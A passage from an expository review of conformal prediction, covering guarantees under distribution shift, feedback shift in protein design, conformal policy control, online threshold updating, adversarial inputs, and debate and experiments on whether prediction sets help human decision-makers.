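Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, explain why unlabelled images cannot reliably fix this. Two hospitals could have scans that look the same overall, but differ in which scans come from patients with a certain disease. At the first, the model easily recognises every case, while at the second it gives the disease a low probability in some cases. Without labels, a method has the same data from both hospitals and must return the same sets. To cover the disease at the second hospital, it must often include the disease in the sets for low-probability scans, which makes the sets at the first hospital larger than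 they need to be.

The result rules out any method that uses no target labels yet keeps both coverage and small sets under every possible shift. A method can still cover every class without target labels if it always returns every possible label. The result also does not apply if the user can justify an assumption linking the old data to the new, such as covariate shift or a change only in how common each class is.

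Han and colleagues also work out how many labels are enough. For K classes and an error of ε in each threshold, the total grows in proportion to K log K / ε². For 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence that every class meets it, their method needs 74 labelled cases per class to give finite thresholds. By the same formula, it needs 101 per class for 1,000 classes. A user who labels cases as they arrive has to keep labelling until the rare classes have enough. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, the total number of labelled cases would have been enough if split evenly, but 59% of classes had no finite threshold.

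Their experiments on real shifts gave more mixed results than the theory might suggest. On corrupted photographs, per-class thresholds set on the original data raised coverage for the worst class from 39% to 67%. When a model that recognises human actions was applied to a dataset recorded with different sensors, the same repair left coverage for the worst class at about zero. Zhou and colleagues make the related point in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering all the kinds of case the model has seen and failing on the rest. They too use labelled target data.

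### When the model's outputs change the data

In protein design, a laboratory trains a model on measured proteins, uses it to propose better ones, and then needs error margins for the proposals. These proposals depend on the data used to train and calibrate the model. Ordinary weighting does not apply here because it assumes that the new distribution does not depend on those data.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues called this feedback covariate shift and extended conformal prediction to it in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). They add the new protein to the dataset with a trial value for its unknown property. They then weight each protein by the probability that the design procedure would have proposed it after training on all the others, divided by the probability of sampling it originally. They repeat this for every trial value, and the prediction set keeps the values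 whose scores are not too extreme under the weights.

Here the laboratory chose both distributions, so it knows the density ratio, which a hospital has to guess. The method still assumes that the relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays fixed, and in general it requires refitting the model many times. It also covers only one round of design, with a procedure chosen beforehand. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that a user loses the guarantee by computing the sets first and then picking a procedure because its sets look good.

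Their own method is meant to make that choice. They define a policy as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The user starts with a policy known to be safe, records its actions and losses, and trains a more ambitious policy. Suppose 5% of the molecules that the safe policy proposes cannot be made, and the new policy is three times as likely to propose each of those. By reweighting the old records, the user can calculate that the new policy's failure rate would be 15% before trying any new molecules.

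If the limit is 10%, the user needs a policy between the two. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio between an action's probability under the deployed policy and its probability under the safe one. A low cap nearly reproduces the safe policy, and a high one nearly reproduces the ambitious policy. The method starts with a low cap and calculates a weighted average loss, assuming the maximum loss for the next action. It raises the cap as long as this average stays within the limit. The cap changes the policy rather than the loss, so the proof can't rely on the monotonicity that the 2022 theorem required. In experiments on designing biological sequences, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the designs because fewer trials went to sequences that could not be made.

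The guarantee needs a safe starting policy, known action probabilities and an environment that responds to actions as it did before. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) identify two further limits in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. First, the theorem requires exact weights, which involve every order in which the data could have arrived. Twenty observations have more than 10¹⁸ orders, so in practice the method uses approximate weights, and its theory does not establish how close they are to the exact ones. Second, the method controls the risk only on average over calibration sets.

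Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with a faster algorithm and add a safety margin large enough to cover all candidate policies at once. Their bound holds with high probability, but only in the limit of many rounds, so they give up the finite-sample guarantee. A limiting result is least informative about an agent's first few rounds, when the agent has the least data.

### Sequences with no assumptions at all

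If the right answer arrives soon after each prediction, the user can correct the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès introduced the approach in 2021. In the version in the textbook, the threshold q changes after each case by

η × (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the threshold stays level when there are nine hits for each miss.

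The proof uses no probability. If the scores lie between 0 and B, a threshold above B admits every answer, so the next case is a hit and the threshold falls, while a threshold below 0 admits nothing, so the next case is a miss and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore stays within a band of width B + η. Its net change after T cases is η times the difference between the number of misses and the target number, αT, so the miss rate is within (B + η)/(ηT) of α. With a 10% target, B = 1, η = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the miss rate is between 7.9% and 12.1%, even if an adversary picked the data.

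However, the user needs the true answer before the next update. An electricity demand forecaster has it within hours, but a hospital may wait months to confirm a diagnosis, and until then it can't adjust the threshold to reflect a change in its patients.

A method can also meet the guarantee with useless sets, by returning every answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. The update rule can behave similarly. The textbook shows that with a constant step size, coverage keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Shrinking the step size over time lets the threshold settle if the model's scores also settle, but it weakens the guarantee. If the step at time t is t^(−0.6), the bound after 1,000 cases allows a gap of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the constant step above.

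Feldman, Bates and colleagues extended the updates from coverage to other losses in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022). Their experiments show that bad patterns of error can remain even when the long-run average is on target. In one test, they counted consecutive misses. The average count would be 1/9 if misses were independent with probability 10%, but on real data with coverage held at 90% it was higher, because the misses came in runs. In another test, a model estimated the distance to each point in a series of images. When the method controlled coverage only over the whole image, coverage of the centre fell below 60% in 17% of time steps. Controlling coverage of the centre as well reduced this to 9.9%. Users can therefore protect against a particular bad pattern, but only if they identify it beforehand.

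When labels arrive promptly, the user can also test whether the data are still exchangeable. The textbook describes one method, which it traces to Vovk and others in 2003. The method ranks each new score among the earlier ones and multiplies the evidence from successive ranks. If the user raises an alarm when the product reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. In a simple version, six scores in a row at the cutoff for the top tenth are enough to raise an alarm. A sharp drop in accuracy would soon trigger one, but a failure limited to a rare class might not.

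### Inputs that an opponent chooses

An opponent who alters an image slightly can make a classifier fail on images it would otherwise classify correctly. *Conformal Risk Control*, which builds on a 2021 proposal by Bates and colleagues, addresses this by calibrating on the worst case. The user fixes a class of alterations, such as changing each pixel by at most some small amount. For every calibration case, the method replaces the loss at each λ with the largest loss that any permitted alteration could cause, and then applies the ordinary rule. If the original losses never rise with λ, neither do the worst-case losses, so the same proof shows that the expected loss on a new case is at most α, whichever permitted alteration the opponent chooses.

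The cases must still be exchangeable before the attack, and the opponent must stay within the class. The user must also be able to compute the worst case, which is hard for a large neural network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far too many to try every combination of changes. Attack software searches for a damaging alteration but may miss the worst one. The calibration losses are then too low, and the guarantee fails. A proven upper limit on the loss would preserve the guarantee but make the sets larger. The 2022 paper states the rule as a theorem, but none of its four experiments involves an attack.

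Some opponents look for unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. Sharma and Dutta calibrated their three models on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, again with a 90% target. Coverage on ImageNet-A was 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP. Their published averages imply that the sets held about 7.7 labels each, roughly twice as many as on artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, where coverage stayed between 87% and 91%. With the simplest score, coverage on ImageNet-A was between 29% and 45%. The worst-case rule doesn't protect against this kind of opponent, because limiting changes to pixels doesn't restrict which photographs the opponent may pick.

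## Whether prediction sets help the people who use them

A hospital can calibrate its model correctly on plenty of recent scans and still find that its doctors diagnose no better with prediction sets than without them. Coverage measures how often the sets contain the correct diagnosis, but patients benefit only if the sets lead doctors to better decisions.

### Recht's critique and the replies

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued on his blog that conformal prediction is a poor basis for decisions. He was criticizing the field in general, not Bates. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use uncertain predictions, described his argument and replied to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024).

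According to Hullman, Recht first makes the familiar complaint that marginal coverage describes how often the procedure is right, not how likely any particular prediction is to be right. She agrees but replies that Recht overlooks partial remedies, such as calibrating each class separately.

The confusion that worries Recht does occur. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that recommends conformal prediction to doctors as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". She also finds that some sceptics make the opposite mistake, writing as if every conformal method offered only marginal coverage.

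Recht also objects that acting on a prediction changes the data. A doctor who sees a worrying prediction set may order a test or start a drug, and the hospital's later records then partly reflect the model's influence. The technical methods for handling this feedback require either knowing the probability of each action or observing outcomes promptly, and a clinic may be able to do neither. Hullman accepts the point but doesn't think it is decisive. The doctor has to decide something today, so the decision made with the set should be compared with the one the doctor would make without it.

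His third complaint is that researchers care more about guarantees than about whether intervals are narrow enough to be useful. A method can guarantee 95% coverage from only two data points, but with so few, split conformal prediction does this by returning every possible answer. Angelopoulos and Bates had themselves warned in 2021 that valid sets can be uninformative. This criticism applies more to the theorems than to the experiments, which usually report set size alongside coverage.

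Recht writes that when users can correct a bad decision later, "point predictions coupled with subsequent action are enough to achieve nearly optimal decisions". Hullman doubts this. A set might remind a hurried doctor of a condition that a single prediction would leave out, but it might also distract the doctor with conditions that don't apply. She thinks only experiments can show which effect is larger.

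The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on her post, objected that Recht's claim can't hold in general. Uncertainty matters much more for one big decision with little chance to adapt than for a long run of small decisions, where a user can go by expected values and adapt along the way. Gelman's example is a forecast that gives a candidate 49% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose would be a terrible summary, because if the forecast is bell-shaped, the candidate still has about a 37% chance of winning.

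Gelman's example is a good argument for reporting uncertainty but a weaker one for reporting a set. At 90% coverage, the prediction set for this election is "wins or loses", which leaves out the 37% figure a campaign or a gambler would want.

### Choosing an action from a set

Hullman and several colleagues developed this difficulty into a general argument in 2025. A prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so a risk-neutral user, who wants the best result on average, has no single best way to act on it. In their example, the three possible states, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the prediction set contains B and C.

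One user might assume the set is right and rescale the priors, which makes B twice as likely as C. Another might treat the two as equally likely. Coverage justifies neither, because the correct probabilities depend on how often this particular set appears when each state is true, and those frequencies can vary widely while coverage stays the same.

Suppose two models both output the set {B, C} in 10% of A cases and include the true state in all remaining cases, so both have 95% coverage. Model 1 outputs {B, C} in 60% of B cases and 60% of C cases. Among patients who get this set, 57% have B and 29% have C. Model 2 outputs it in 30% of B cases and 90% of C cases, so 33% of the patients who get it have B and 50% have C.

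Now suppose a doctor can treat for B alone, treat for C alone, or give a broad treatment that covers both. Treating for one condition alone has a benefit of 10 if the patient has that condition and 0 otherwise. The broad treatment has a benefit of 5 if the true state is B or C and 0 if it is A. The table gives the results for patients whose prediction set is {B, C}.

| Treatment | Average benefit, Model 1 | Average benefit, Model 2 | Worst benefit if the set is right |
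|---|---|---|---|
| For B alone | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| For C alone | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Broad | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5 |

A risk-neutral doctor should treat for B with Model 1 and for C with Model 2, but the set and its coverage are identical for both models. The doctor could choose between the treatments using well-calibrated probabilities. The method computes the set from the model's scores, so the set contains no information about the patient beyond what is in the scores. But a neural network's raw probabilities are often badly calibrated, and a doctor who trusted them could do worse than one who saw only the set.

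The last column of the table suggests a different aim. Also in 2025, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, considered a risk-averse user who wants the highest benefit they can count on with a chosen probability, say 95%. They proved that prediction sets are the right way to express uncertainty for this user, and that the best policy is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Here that action is the broad treatment, which has a benefit of at least 5 whenever the set contains the true state, whichever model produced the set.

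With Model 1, the broad treatment gives 1.4 points less benefit on average than treating for B. Accepting that loss in return for this security may make sense when a user faces one large decision and needs an acceptable result. It makes less sense for a hospital that treats thousands of patients for a minor complaint, where good and bad results average out.

The aim also does not account for how large the losses are in the remaining 5% of cases. If the broad treatment killed patients with A, the rule would still choose it here, because A is not in the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) corrects for this with a policy that also weighs losses outside the set and an algorithm that builds sets to suit that policy while keeping marginal coverage. In tests that included medical diagnosis, the algorithm made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives, particularly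 when errors outside the set caused large losses. The user has to assign a number to every possible loss beforehand, which few doctors have done.

### Experiments with people

People who receive a set don't usually work out its worst case, so theory can't show whether sets help them. The most favourable evidence comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a preregistered randomised trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024). They recruited 450 people online for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the three labels the model rated most likely, and 50 saw a conformal set.

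Cresswell and colleagues first measured how often the three-label sets contained the right answer in the calibration data, then set the target coverage of the conformal sets to that rate. Both groups saw the coverage figure, but not the model's ranking or probabilities. In the table, the effect size is the gain in average accuracy over the three-label sets, divided by the standard deviation across participants.

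| Task | Possible labels | Average conformal set | Coverage, three labels | Coverage, conformal | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.7 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.5 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 10 | 1.8 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

People did better with conformal sets than with the other sets on all three tasks, even though the conformal sets had slightly lower coverage on the test data. They also did better with conformal sets than unaided, with effect sizes of 0.8 to 1.0. Conformal sets made people reliably faster only on the names task.

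Most of the benefit seems to come from small sets, and people improved most when the set held a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 new participants less efficient sets for the emotions task, averaging 2.8 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% for three-label sets. Accuracy at any given set size barely changed, but there were fewer single-label sets.

A single-label set is in effect a point prediction with a signal that the model is confident, but its accuracy is not separately guaranteed. If half of all sets contain every label, and so are never wrong, overall coverage can be 90% even when the other half are single-label sets that are right only 80% of the time. A commenter on Hullman's post warned that users will assume single-label sets are the safest cases and at least 90% accurate.

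The trial is good evidence that a set of varying size beats an unranked set of fixed size, but it didn't test sets against point predictions, which Recht recommends, or against probabilities. On the emotions task the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, while people using conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. The model alone also did better on the names task. Participants would have been right more often if they had always accepted the top answer, but nobody told them which answer that was.

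In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared how people labelled images with no help, with a model's top answer and its probability, with the top ten answers and their probabilities, and with a conformal set built for 95% coverage. Some images resembled the model's training data, and the researchers altered others so that they did not. Hullman, a co-author, described the experiment on her blog.

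On familiar images, the sets offered little advantage over either of the ranked displays, and for some kinds of image they lowered accuracy. People did slightly better with the sets on unfamiliar images. This is surprising because those sets were long, averaging about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones, and a few had more than a hundred.

The two studies' main findings conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 or 20 possible labels and compared sets of about two labels with an unranked list. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet, which has far more labels, so their sets averaged 11 to 30 labels even on familiar images. They compared those sets with displays that included probabilities. Short sets help people, but long sets are mostly no improvement on a ranked list.

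The advantage on unfamiliar images probably has another cause: the conformal sets contained the right answer more often. They did so for 95% of the unfamiliar images that participants saw, compared with 83% for the top ten and 70% for the top answer. Hullman therefore thinks the result is most relevant where users expect conformal sets to hold up better than the alternatives when the data change, and she doubts that users could know this in advance. Sharma and Dutta's results on deliberately difficult photographs suggest her doubt is justified.

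Neither experiment tested doctors. Hullman says that her team would have preferred a medical task, but that physicians are hard to recruit.

Average accuracy can also hide harm to some groups. In the object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone. A 2025 study by Cresswell and colleagues found that prediction sets can help some groups of cases more than others. Giving every group the same coverage produced more inequality than ordinary marginal coverage did, because equal coverage requires larger sets for the groups that are difficult for the model, and larger sets help people less. Making the sets similar in size across groups reduced the inequality.

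The standard answer to the complaint that coverage holds only on average is to calibrate each group separately. This provably equalises coverage across groups, but the people who use the sets may then make less equal decisions. A hospital would have to measure its doctors' accuracy in each group to detect the problem, because coverage alone would not reveal it.

### Guarantees on actions

Another response is to calibrate the decision itself instead of showing people sets. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which Angelopoulos and others wrote before Recht's posts, does this for automated systems. For example, a robot moving among pedestrians has a setting that controls how cautiously it plans. The method adjusts this setting after each outcome, much as the online methods adjust a threshold. The bound on the robot's average loss needs no assumption about how pedestrians behave, so it holds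 even if, as Recht objects, actions change the data. Like the online methods, this one needs prompt feedback, and it also needs a setting cautious enough to be safe. A bound on the long-run average is of little use for a decision that someone makes only once.

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, a 2024 preprint by Bates with Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and others, presents a method that sorts patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. The method guarantees predictive value, meaning that a chosen share of the high-risk group has the condition and a chosen share of the low-risk group is free of it.

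Coverage can be high while predictive value is poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a brain haemorrhage, and a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 have one. The model is wrong about 100 patients, with 50 false alarms and 50 missed haemorrhages, so its single-label sets have 90% coverage, but only half of its flags are correct. A guarantee on predictive value rules this out. It also fixes the weakness of single-label sets, because it applies to exactly the patients for whom the model gives a definite answer.

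The triage guarantee is still an average over everyone in a group, not a probability for one patient. The hospital needs its own labelled scans, and new ones if the condition becomes rarer, because a larger share of the model's alarms will then be false. A weak model can also meet the guarantee by classifying most patients as uncertain, which helps doctors very little.

Many hospitals already have a procedure that they are reluctant to replace. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the existing procedure and departs from it only as often as a risk limit requires. The user defines an unacceptable outcome and the highest rate they will tolerate. For each case, a model estimates how much a fallback action would reduce the chance of that outcome. The method switches to the fallback when the estimated reduction exceeds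 a threshold set on calibration data.

For example, suppose the current procedure ends badly for 15% of patients and the limit is 10%. If a tenth of patients face a 50% risk, they account for 5 of the 15 percentage points. Referring only those patients to a specialist who always prevents the bad outcome would meet the limit. Choosing patients at random would require referring a third of all patients. Joshi and colleagues ran tests on chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, on routing questions between modes of a language model, and on synthetic data. They met or nearly met their limits while changing far fewer decisions than random switching would.

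This avoids the problem in the three-state example, because the user receives an action and doesn't have to interpret a set. The strength of the guarantee depends on the fallback. If the fallback can never lead to the unacceptable outcome, switching more often can only reduce the loss, and the expected risk stays within the limit for any exchangeable data. If the fallback sometimes fails, switching more often can increase the loss, and the expected risk may exceed the limit. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, but only if there is enough data, the cases are independent, and the estimated reductions pick out patients who really do benefit. The constant in that bound depends on the data distribution, so a hospital can't tell from the bound how far its own risk might exceed the limit. The exact guarantee applies to specialist referral only if the hospital assumes that its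 specialists never make the mistake in question.
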